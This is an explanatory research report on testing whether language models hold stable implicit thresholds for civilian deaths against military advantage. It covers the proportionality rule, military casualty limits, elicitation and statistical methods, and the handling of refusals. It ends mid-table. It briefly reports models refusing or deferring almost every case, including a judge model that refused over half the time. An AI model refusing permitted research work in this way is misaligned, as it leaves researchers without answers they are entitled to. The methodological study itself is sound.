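# Do language models hold stable implicit trade-offs between civilian harm and military advantage?

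## The proportionality rule and what an exchange rate would be

In the law of war, the proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Georgetown Law, in its *Introduction to IHL Series* (2026), stresses that the law accepts some civilian casualties as part of war and bans only excessive ones. Someone therefore has to weigh lives against military gain before each attack.

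Anyone can put such a case to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask whether the attack should go ahead. If the model approves an attack with five expected civilian deaths but rejects the same attack with fifty, its answers imply a trade-off somewhere between those numbers, even if it never states one. That trade-off may be stable, or it may vary with the wording of the question, with the nationality of the victims, or by chance. To tell which, one needs to know what the law requires and what kind of number could describe an answer.

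### What the rule requires

The proportionality rule is written in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths or injuries, damage to civilian objects, or combination of these would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive harm, and must cancel or suspend it if the excess becomes apparent later. Some states have never ratified the Protocol, but *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018, for the think tank Chatham House) found general agreement that the rule is also customary law, which binds states regardless of what they have signed.

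The proportionality rule is easy to confuse with several related rules. Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition store on the ground floor of a building where families live. A separate body of law governs whether the army was right to go to war at all, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a legal reference work, states that the limits on attacks bind both sides however just their cause. The law on going to war also has its own "proportionality" test, which concerns the size of a response in self-defence. Another rule, distinction, requires the army to aim only at military objectives. The ammunition store qualifies because it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. The families are not military objectives, so the army may not aim an attack at them, however large the advantage.

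The army must also take precautions. It must verify the target, choose the weapon and method that minimize civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances allow. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Military necessity permits the force that a lawful military purpose requires, but a necessary attack can still be excessive. In 2013, a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the Old Bridge at Mostar was a military objective and that destroying it may have been necessary, but that the harm to the civilians who depended on it was disproportionate. The appeals chamber later quashed the finding on other grounds, which limits its value as precedent.

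A language model might reject the strike because the store could be a shop, which is an objection about distinction, or because a smaller bomb would do, which is an objection about precaution. Neither answer shows how many civilian deaths the model would accept to destroy the store, so a useful test case has to establish that the store is a military target and rule out better alternatives before asking about proportionality. Comparing two targets of equal military value won't help much either, since the model can pick the smaller death toll without weighing it against military advantage.

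The law sets no number for how much harm is excessive, and Gillard found no guidance on the word in the Protocol or in military manuals. The first draft of the treaty used "proportionate" instead, which some states refused to accept. Everyone agrees only on the extreme cases. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, while an air strike on an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field would not. In between, attackers have "a fairly broad margin of judgment", a phrase Gillard takes from the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol. Courts have done little to narrow that margin, because few cases have reached them and those were criminal prosecutions, where the question was whether the harm was *clearly* excessive. Officers given identical cases also disagree with one another.

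Even what should be weighed is unsettled. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor and listed the questions it could not resolve: how to value military advantage relative to civilian injury, what to include in each total, over what time and area to measure, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own soldiers to spare civilians. It is clearer that the advantage has to be military, so political gains and damage to civilian morale don't count. Probability also matters, and Gillard gives less weight to deaths and advantages that are unlikely.

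Commanders make this judgement before the attack, and the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available then. The result can be very different from what the commander expected. In Mosul on 17 March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than a hundred civilians died. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, the general who approved the strike did not know that those people were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused had he known. Working out what someone was willing to trade requires the estimate they had when they decided, so the death toll in Mosul does not show that the general thought two snipers were worth a hundred lives.

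### The numbers that armed forces have used

Armed forces have nonetheless attached numbers to the rule. The best-known is the American non-combatant casualty value (NCV), the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher approval. In Defense Daily, Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, traced the NCV to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance, so that a commander who expected four civilian deaths and had a limit of six could go ahead without an argument.

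For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30. In a report on the war, Human Rights Watch wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorise any target with an estimate of more than 30 civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon analyst quoted by Business Insider in *After the Iraq invasion*, said that up to 29 deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", but 30 meant going to Rumsfeld or President Bush. The two accounts also differ on whether the number counted casualties or only deaths. On either account, the figure determined who had to approve a strike and did not forbid any. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that between 24 and 28 targets with high estimates went to the president for review, and that American forces struck 20 of them.

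In later campaigns the number depended on the target. Gersten put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander, and The National (2024) reported a similar range. The value was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, but commanders could still accept civilian deaths. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for an NCV of 15, and being told to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and perhaps a boastful one, but it fits what happened to the high-estimate targets in Iraq. Gillard warns against reading such limits as interpretations of the law, since policy is often stricter than the law requires. NATO's campaign in Libya, for instance, had an allowance of zero.

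The estimates themselves were rough. In the US Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on how to prepare a strike, officers have five questions to answer:

1. Can they positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still do the job?
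4. If not, how many civilians are likely to be killed or injured?
5. Is that harm excessive, and does the decision have to go to a higher level of command?

The fourth answer came from the area affected, the estimated population density and a casualty multiplier. It left out weapon malfunctions, delivery errors and passersby. Garlasco told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not checked such predictions against actual deaths in the more than twenty years he had worked on the subject, so it is hard to know how accurate an estimate of 30 was. The Pentagon removed NCVs from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman said they had proved neither effective nor useful.

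The other widely quoted number is 20. Ynetnews, summarising a New York Times investigation of December 2024, reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, the Israeli high command authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. In earlier operations, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt; sometimes they could risk five, and rarely ten or more. The original article, Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters*, describes four risk levels, with ceilings of 0, 5, 10 and 20 deaths, the highest of which became the standard. The new authority covered strikes on low-ranking fighters, which meant, according to AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, that the military could now strike them at home among relatives and neighbours.

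Senior officers also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that exceeded the limit of twenty, knowing that each could endanger more than a hundred civilians. A separate order capped the number of civilians put at risk by all strikes at 500 a day, but the military dropped that cap two days later. From November 2023, it halved the per-strike limit for low-priority strikes. The Israeli military confirmed that its rules had changed and said that its forces had consistently used lawful means. Whatever the limit, officers still had a legal duty to judge whether each strike was proportionate.

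The figures of 30 for bin Laden and 20 for an ordinary fighter are limits on how much civilian harm an officer could accept without asking a superior. An officer might have refused a strike well below the limit, so the figures don't establish that one army valued civilians far less than the other. They do show that an institution can change its numbers greatly in a day while the law stays the same. A senior Israeli officer explained the change by saying that the country believed it faced an existential threat. That reason can be disputed, but it is a claim about the facts of the war, unlike a change in the wording of an order.

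### Thresholds and exchange rates

Suppose the ammunition store in the earlier example holds 100 rockets. A respondent, either an officer or a language model, sees the case many times with only the number of expected civilian deaths changed. The respondent nearly always approves the attack at two deaths and nearly always rejects it at twenty. The respondent's *threshold* for this attack is the number of expected civilian deaths at which approval and rejection are equally likely, which in this example is eight.

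An *exchange rate* is how much of one thing a chooser gives up for a unit of another. For the proportionality rule, it is the civilian harm accepted per unit of military advantage, which in this case is eight deaths per 100 rockets, or 0.08 per rocket. Military advantage, which is what an attack is expected to contribute militarily, has no natural scale. Counting rockets works for one invented rocket store, but researchers usually need a stand-in such as the target's rank or the strike's chance of success. An exchange rate per step of rank cannot be converted into one per percentage point of success. A threshold does not require a unit of advantage, but it describes only one attack.

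If the store holds 200 rockets, a judge with a constant exchange rate would have a threshold of sixteen deaths. If the threshold is twelve instead, the second hundred rockets raised it by only four, and the average rate has fallen from 0.08 to 0.06 deaths per rocket. That lower rate can be reasonable, for example if the enemy could never have fired more than 150 rockets before the front moved. The rate can also rise with scale. Gillard's example is anti-aircraft sites, where the gain from destroying one may depend on destroying the others nearby, so the last site is worth more than the first.

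Let *a* be the military advantage, *h* the expected deaths and *T(a)* the threshold for an attack with advantage *a*. The judge tends to approve an attack when *h* is below *T(a)*. A constant exchange rate means that *T(a)* = *k* × *a*, with the same *k* for every attack. Coherence is a much weaker requirement, met when a set of choices fits one ordering of outcomes without contradiction. If more advantage is better and more deaths are worse, then *T(a)* must not fall as *a* rises, other things being equal. A judge who accepts ten deaths to destroy 100 rockets but refuses ten deaths to destroy 200 violates this condition. A judge who approves a strike at twelve deaths but rejects the identical strike at six is also incoherent. If the verdict flips when "dead civilians" is replaced with "collateral damage", that is a framing effect, a change of answer caused by wording when the relevant facts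 stay the same. Variation in the rate between targets is not in itself evidence of incoherence or a framing effect.

The ratio of civilians to fighters killed in a war is not an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. In December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule*, a commentary on the legal website JURIST, objects that the rule applies to single attacks, not to a conflict as a whole. The ratio also combines attacks of very different military value, and it counts actual deaths, whereas the rule concerns expected deaths.

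### Language models and the targeting process

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions and instructions. It writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 70 per cent at the decisive point and "reject" has 30, about three in ten runs of the identical prompt will end in rejection. Such differences are called *sampling variation*. In a model that reasons at length before it answers, an early random choice of word can also lead to a different argument.

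A user can often set the software to choose the most probable word every time. The answers then vary much less, but a model with a 51 per cent probability of approving an attack gives the same answer as one with a 99 per cent probability. One reply to one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off, and researchers have to repeat the question. A model can give different answers across runs and still have a stable tendency, for example if it approves an attack in 70 per cent of runs today, next week and after a harmless rewording. If the rewording reduced the approval rate to 20 per cent, the tendency would not be stable.

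The question has become practical because armed forces now use language models to help choose targets. In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, reported that language models had been used to identify and prioritise targets in the American war on Iran. The models were part of a larger set of AI tools, which the United States credits with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war.

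Shoker and Dorsey's article is a commentary, and it does not claim that a model decided whether the expected harm of any strike was excessive. Identifying a target is mostly a matter of distinction. Prioritising targets is closer to a proportionality judgement, because ranking one above another requires some view of what each is worth, which is half of that judgement. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports from Gaza that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. An officer with that little time may simply accept the model's ranking, in which case any instability in the model's weighing would directly affect the decision.

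Shoker and Dorsey say that international law and military decision support are not among the subjects that determine whether a laboratory considers a new model safe enough to sell. The companies set most of these standards themselves, and legislation has largely followed their priorities, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. A questionnaire about hypothetical strikes would not satisfy Shoker and Dorsey, who want tests of the whole system: the model, its data, its operators and the speed at which they work. A model whose threshold is steady on a questionnaire might still behave differently in a hurried command post. But if the threshold moves when someone rewords the question, the model would be a poor candidate for use there, and laboratories can currently release a model without checking for this.

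## How a model's trade-off is elicited and measured

Most tests check whether a model knows the law, but not whether it has a steady threshold for excessive civilian harm. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions on military law and doctrine, describes a target whose destruction will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The model must then identify the main constraint on the attack, and the correct option restates the proportionality rule. Choosing that option doesn't require judging whether 15 casualties are excessive, so a model can answer correctly and still approve the strike at 15 casualties, or at 150.

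Researchers can elicit a model's trade-off by asking it for a number, asking it to approve or reject particular attacks, varying many features of a scenario at once, or letting it act in a simulated war.

### Asking for a maximum number

The quickest method is to describe an attack and ask for the largest number of expected civilian deaths at which it would still be proportionate. Each reply is a direct estimate of the threshold, so a few dozen runs give a usable median. The median is safer than the mean, which a single reply of 10,000 would distort. A model may reply that the law sets no number, which is correct but gives the researcher no threshold to record. Any number in the prompt can pull the reply towards it. Even if the prompt contains no numbers, the model's training data probably include the American limit of 30 and the Israeli limit of 20, and the model may simply repeat them.

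A bigger worry is that the stated number may have little to do with what the model would decide. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models clinical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, they asked how probable the illness was and how much worse it is to miss an illness than to diagnose one that isn't there. From the decisions and the probabilities, they calculated the relative weight on these two errors that best explained each model's decisions.

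The stated ratios were often exaggerated. In only 24 per cent of cases did GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting make the decision implied by its own stated ratio, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. The best model did so in 58 per cent. Ratios inferred from the decisions matched 61 to 82 per cent of them, though that comparison favours the inferred ratios because they came from the same decisions. Missed diagnoses are very different from bombed houses, but it's hard to see why models would describe their own trade-offs better in war than in medicine.

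### Asking for approval at different death tolls

The alternative is a forced choice, a question with only two allowed answers, repeated with different death tolls as in the rocket example. Each question goes in a new conversation, because a model's answers may otherwise just stay consistent with its earlier ones. The method takes hundreds of runs, since a single yes gives much less information than a stated maximum. Its advantage is that every answer is a judgment on an attack, which is also what the law requires of a commander.

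The words "yes" and "no" can also bias a model's answers. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten recent models twenty moral dilemmas, sometimes asking whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, showed a bias of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, which Huang traced to a tendency to answer "no" and to choose whichever option was listed last.

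Researchers can correct for this by asking both ways, in both orders, and averaging the results. If a model approves an attack in 70 per cent of runs when approval means saying yes, and in 50 per cent when approval means saying no, the estimate is 60 per cent and the 20-point gap measures how much the choice of word changes the answer. Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the replies. The models committed to a course of action in about 97.5 per cent of replies, and the verdicts agreed well with ratings on a graded scale. Free-text answers therefore work, provided that someone checks the classifier.

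A yes/no question also excludes answers that an officer might well give, such as approving the strike only at night, when the street is empty. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons policy, then reran a sample with "None of the above" added. The models took that option in 19 per cent of replies about escalating a crisis and 39 per cent of the others, mostly to combine listed options or attach conditions. In a targeting case, a researcher who forces a conditional answer into a "no" will mistake it for a judgement about how many deaths are excessive.

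### Varying several features at once

A conjoint experiment is a survey that varies several features of a scenario at once to estimate how much each one changes the answer. The researcher writes a scenario with gaps for features such as the target's rank, the strike's chance of success, the expected deaths and the civilians' nationality, and fills them at random. The usual result is an *average marginal component effect*, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines as the average effect of one value of a feature compared with another, with the mix of the other features held equal. For example, the researcher subtracts the approval rate across all scenarios with 15 deaths from the rate across all those with 5. Both groups contain the same mix of ranks and nationalities, so those features can't explain the difference.

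Two such effects can give an exchange rate. In a hypothetical case, raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent raises the approval rate by 20 percentage points, and raising the number of deaths from 5 to 15 lowers it by 20. The two changes cancel out, so over that range one extra death offsets a four-point increase in the chance of success. This rate can be calculated without asking the model to state one.

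These averages can hide how a model decides. If a model rejects every strike that is unlikely to succeed and considers civilians only in the rest, the average effect of deaths will look small, and it will shrink further if the researcher includes more such strikes. The choice of values also limits what researchers can calculate. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) varied seven features, each with two values, in five war scenarios, and ran each scenario's 128 versions 100 times. Civilian deaths were either at least 10,000 or at most 5,000, and the chance of victory was either at least 70 per cent or at most 30. Because these ranges are open-ended, they can't be used to calculate how many deaths a model trades for each percentage point in the chance of victory. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and their scores clustered towards the two ends, so an average near the middle could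 describe a model that rarely gives a middling answer. Chupilkin also asked about invading a country, a decision that the proportionality rule doesn't cover.

### Observing choices in a simulation

Researchers can also infer the trade-off from a model's actions in a simulation, without asking it for a judgement. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had each of three models play all six countries in a simulated air war of 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Drinkall then gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target (one with both civilian and military functions) an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks of that kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, one on a railway station as 30 and one on a hospital as 210. Drinkall used the average over all these strikes as the measure of the model's tolerance for civilian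 harm, based on the American NCV.

This measure differs from the proportionality rule more than it appears to. It assigns no death toll to strikes on airbases and command bunkers, so it leaves out civilians who would die near a military target, who are the people the rule concerns. It does count deaths from strikes on hospitals, but deliberately attacking a civilian hospital breaches a separate rule, distinction. The measure also assigns no value to military advantage, so a decision to bomb the railway station could reflect a high weight on the station or a low weight on the passengers' lives. Because the score is an average, a model that hits one bridge gets the same score as a model that hits forty.

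Drinkall treats the death tolls as relative indicators and acknowledges that half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that there were only ten runs for each model in each region. In any simulation of this kind, the model also faces a slightly different situation in each run after the first turn, so the researcher can't simply repeat the same question. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from how the models split a sum of money and how they accepted or rejected a series of job offers. The sequential job choices were harder to fit to any consistent preference. Simulations are probably the best way to find out what a model does in a war, but they are a poor way to measure the preferences behind its actions.

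### Finding a stand-in for military advantage

An exchange rate needs a stand-in for military advantage, and each one brings something else with it.

The target's rank is easy to understand and matches how armies set their limits. But nobody can say whether killing a general brings as much military advantage as killing two colonels or ten. Rank also comes with fame and blame, so a model might accept more deaths to kill a notorious commander because it treats him as deserving to die, rather than because of the military advantage.

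If the target stays the same, doubling the chance of success doubles the expected advantage, but it also changes the expected harm. A more accurate strike kills more civilians on average if a miss would land in an empty field, and fewer if it would land on the apartment block next door. The prompt therefore has to state the expected deaths separately. Even stating a probability may alter the trade-off. When Yamin and colleagues added explicit probabilities to their medical cases, the models deferred less and the trade-offs implied by their decisions shifted. Chupilkin's measure, the chance of victory, has a different problem because it concerns a whole war rather than one attack.

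Weapons destroyed are easy to count, though, as with the rockets, the second hundred may be worth less than the first. Soldiers' lives saved are convenient because they share a unit with the harm, but they turn the question into a choice between two groups of people. A verbal label such as "significant" doesn't specify the advantage, so the model may interpret it differently each time.

Using two stand-ins and comparing the results is a reasonable precaution. It is easier, though, to judge whether a model's trade-off is stable than whether its rate is right. If a rewording doubles the number of civilian deaths that a model accepts to kill a general, the trade-off is unstable no matter what killing the general is worth.

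### The approval curve

A logistic curve condenses yes/no answers at several death tolls into a few numbers. Let *P* be the probability that the model approves an attack. The odds of approval are *P*/(1 − *P*), so a probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and the *logit* of *P* is the natural logarithm of those odds. The curve is:

logit P(approve) = *a* + *b*·ln(advantage) − *c*·ln(deaths)

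The researcher estimates the constants *a*, *b* and *c* from the answers (*a* no longer stands for the advantage itself). A high *a* means a general readiness to approve, *b* measures how strongly approval rises with advantage, and *c* measures how strongly it falls with deaths. Using logarithms assumes that equal ratios have equal effects, so going from 5 to 10 deaths changes the odds as much as going from 50 to 100.

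At the threshold the odds are 1 and the logit is 0, which gives:

*a* + *b*·ln(advantage) = *c*·ln(threshold)

threshold = e^(*a*/*c*) × advantage^(*b*/*c*)

Only the ratios *a*/*c* and *b*/*c* affect the threshold. Doubling all three constants makes the model's choices more consistent on either side of the threshold but doesn't move it. If *b* equals *c*, the threshold is proportional to the advantage, and e^(*a*/*c*) is the constant exchange rate *k* from the previous section. If *b* is smaller than *c*, the threshold grows more slowly than the advantage. In the rocket example, if the threshold rose from eight to twelve when the store doubled, *b*/*c* would be about 0.58.

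In an example with invented figures, a researcher describes a strike on a command post four times, changing the death toll each time, and then repeats the four descriptions in a different wording.

| Expected civilian deaths | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, first wording | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Odds of approval, first wording | about 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Approval, second wording | 98% | 94% | 80% | 50% |

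In the first wording, the threshold is 20 deaths. Each doubling of the deaths divides the odds by four. This factor is 2^*c* in the curve, so *c* is 2. In the second wording, the threshold is 40, so the model accepts twice the harm even though the target and the civilians are the same.

The same shift raises approval by 30 percentage points at 20 deaths but by only four at 5 deaths, where the model was already nearly certain to approve. Huang found this pattern in real answers, with large biases on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and almost none where it was nearly certain. A study that uses only easy cases can therefore make an unstable model look steady. Huang fitted a similar curve to separate the sideways shift from the steepness, but one model, Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, was so decisive that the data could not determine how far a change of form would shift its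 curve.

The curve can't include a case with no deaths, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher should run that case separately. A model that rejects the strike even when no civilian is at risk is doing so for some reason other than proportionality, and has no threshold to measure. Other models may reject one strike in ten however harmless it is, so that approval never gets near 100 per cent. Perception researchers have the same problem when people press the wrong button. Their usual remedy, described in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), is to estimate a *lapse rate* for such answers along with the threshold and the slope. Leaving out the lapse rate can flatten the fitted curve and shift the estimated threshold.

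### Telling a shift from chance

Two batches of runs will give slightly different thresholds even if the wording has no effect. If the invented percentages came from 100 runs at each death toll in each wording, logistic regression would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 23 deaths for the first threshold and 33 to 48 for the second. The second threshold is twice the first, and the interval for that ratio is about 1.6 to 2.5. This is well above 1, the ratio expected if the wording had no effect, so sampling variation is unlikely to explain the difference. With ten runs at each death toll, the interval would be roughly 1 to 4, and chance could account for the doubling. The second threshold is less certain because none of the death tolls tested is above it. Adding a case with 80 deaths would reduce that uncertainty more than repeating the case with five.

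A *bootstrap* also estimates an interval for the threshold, but with fewer assumptions. The computer draws a new set of answers at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then refits the curve. It does this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting thresholds form the interval.

Showing that a model is sensitive to wording in general requires testing many scenarios and treating each scenario, rather than each response, as the unit of evidence. Repeating the same two wordings a million times would show only that the model responds differently to those two texts. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses but calculated confidence intervals by resampling their 151 scenarios. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, but each comparison uses at most eighteen dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) takes another approach, analyzing a survey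 of 132 people with a regression that gives each scenario and each respondent a separate baseline, so that a few unusual dilemmas aren't mistaken for a general effect.

### Tests of stability

*Repetition* is the simplest test. The researcher asks the identical question many times, ideally on different days, and the approval rate should change by no more than sampling variation allows. Requiring every answer to agree is too strict, because even a model with a fixed threshold can give mixed answers when a case is close. The invented model above has a fixed threshold for the first wording, yet five runs would all agree 73 per cent of the time at 5 deaths, 33 per cent at 10 and only 6 per cent at 20. Jensen and colleagues ran every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts about nuclear escalation, which may just mean that the cases were close calls. Low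 agreement is still a serious problem for an officer who asks once, especially as models mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five runs in 24 per cent of the escalation prompts.

*Rewording* changes the phrasing but not the facts. The ratio of the two thresholds should be close to 1, and the researcher has to set an acceptable range in advance, for example 0.8 to 1.25. The whole confidence interval should fall within that range. The absence of a significant shift is not enough to show that the model is stable, because a study with very few runs could miss a real shift. The new wording must also keep all the relevant facts. Cook and colleagues found that models became more selfish when a split of money between two parties was presented as a currency exchange, but the new version also hid the social setting, which a reasonable person might consider relevant.

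The third test is a *monotonic response*, meaning that approval should never rise as deaths increase or fall as advantage increases. This test requires the raw approval rates, because a fitted logistic curve slopes in only one direction and hides any reversal. Chance can easily explain a small reversal, such as a model approving 80 of 100 runs at ten deaths and 83 of 100 at twelve.

Another kind of contradiction appears only across three linked comparisons. Suppose a model prefers destroying a depot and killing 5 civilians to destroying a command post and killing 15, and prefers the command post strike to one that kills a general and 40 civilians. It should then prefer the depot strike to the strike on the general. If it doesn't, its choices form a cycle and fit no ordering. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counted such cycles in models' pairwise choices between outcomes.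 *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies the idea to seven moral principles and argues that researchers should establish whether an ordering exists before they compare it with human judgements. Random choices produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, so a model's rate must be lower than that to suggest an ordering. Even a model with no cycles may not be making a sensible trade-off, since one that always picks the smaller death toll will never produce a cycle or weigh military advantage.

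*Agreement between question formats* requires that a stated maximum, a set of yes/no verdicts and a free-text answer lead to about the same threshold. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) compared formats on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as free movement, to serve some other interest. These scenarios trade a harm against a public purpose, though the trade-off is milder than in a bombing. The models rated each restriction from 1 to 5, and in separate runs wrote a paragraph that another model rated on the same scale. Qwen 2.5 gave similar answers both ways, while Llama 3.3's answers differed between the two formats in every language tested. Four people also judged 20 of the scenarios. On the rating scale no model differed significantly from them, but in free text nine of eleven did, mostly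 by endorsing restrictions more readily. Four people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a questionnaire can miss problems that appear in conversation.

The last and most demanding test is *agreement between stated judgement and action*. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the principles a model gives when asked general questions, and revealed preferences, which show in its choices in concrete situations. For the proportionality rule, one would measure the model's threshold with a questionnaire, then have the model plan a campaign and see which strikes it proposes. The model has to be given the same casualty estimates in both tasks, because if it makes its own while planning, a difference between the results might come from those estimates and not from its values.

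There is reason to expect a gap between a model's moral judgements and its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, concludes that this gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put models in charge of states in simulated nuclear crises, warns that a model that seems restrained in one context may behave very differently in another. Neither paper measured a threshold for civilian deaths, so the size of the gap in targeting decisions is an open question.

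### Refusals and hedged answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer questions about killing people, and researchers often drop these refusals before the analysis. Dropping them biases the measured trade-off if refusals are related to what the model would otherwise have answered, as they probably are.

If the invented model with a threshold of 20 refuses to answer in 60 per cent of the runs where it would have rejected the strike, 100 runs at 20 deaths give 50 approvals, 20 rejections and 30 refusals. Excluding the refusals makes the approval rate appear to be 71 per cent. It also multiplies the odds of approval by 2.5 at every death toll and raises the estimated threshold from 20 to about 32, although the model has become no more willing to approve a strike.

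If refusals are more common for one nationality, dropping them can also create or hide a difference between nationalities. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied this with questions about people with mental health conditions in everyday settings, such as renting a room. Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none. Dropping refusals, as is standard practice, would have removed that disparity from the data. In a second set of questions, the refusal filter at first missed 20 replies about North Koreans because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. That error alone would have cut the measured ratio of refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

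Counting every refusal as a rejection is also wrong, because a model that won't discuss lethal force has not judged the harm excessive. It is safer to report approvals, rejections and refusals separately for each death toll and nationality, and to estimate the threshold with and without counting refusals as rejections. For the invented model, this gives a range from 20 to 32. If the range is wider than the effect under study, the data can't show whether the effect exists.

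Hedged answers need their own category because they can be mistaken for refusals. A reply such as "I can't make this decision for you, but the strike appears proportionate" is an approval, but a filter that searches for "I can't" would discard it. Kashif and colleagues recommend this separation, partly because hedges and refusals followed opposite patterns. Of the replies that answered, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

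A third option, such as referring the strike to a superior, would be realistic because the NCV worked that way. But some of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested deferred almost every case when they could, leaving few decisions from which to infer a trade-off. Models used to score answers can also refuse. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge of free-text answers and replaced it after it refused more than half the time.

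Excluding models that give no usable figures can bias a comparison. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of predictions about the 2024 American presidential election, had to exclude several models for this reason, and it warns that the remaining ones may be those most likely to give a number. In a comparison of thresholds for civilian deaths, the models least likely to approve a strike could be excluded in the same way, and the average of the rest would then overstate how permissive the models are.

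## What models weigh in simulated war decisions

No published study appears to have asked a language model whether to approve a strike while varying both the expected civilian deaths and the value of the target. The closest in design, *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, combines deaths, injuries and damage to objects with military advantage, but it uses Q-learning instead of a language model. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward. The designers set that reward, so the resulting trade-off is largely theirs. The evidence on language models comes from related tasks: deciding whether to start a war, choosing actions in a simulated war, and drafting battle plans that have to respect the law.

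### Victory against civilian deaths

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin cast GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced, as the leader of a nuclear-armed country. One of the five scenarios has 190,000 troops massed on a neighbour's border for "winter exercises", much like Russia's position in early 2022. In another, a great power is about to seize a self-governing island that has asked for help. The model receives a scenario and a list of forecasts, then answers with a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The experiment produced 64,000 answers.

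The average score was 35. A high chance of victory raised it by 22.9 points, and high civilian deaths lowered it by 5.7. The ratios in the last column are the first effect divided by the second. They are not in Chupilkin's paper, which reports the two effects separately.

| Scenario | Effect of high chance of victory | Effect of high civilian deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive war | +23.6 | −6.0 | 3.9 |
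| Humanitarian intervention | +22.0 | −4.7 | 4.7 |
| War over spheres of influence | +24.9 | −3.9 | 6.3 |
| Separatist conflict | +20.0 | −5.1 | 3.9 |
| Support of a partner | +23.8 | −8.6 | 2.8 |
| All five | +22.9 | −5.7 | 4.0 |

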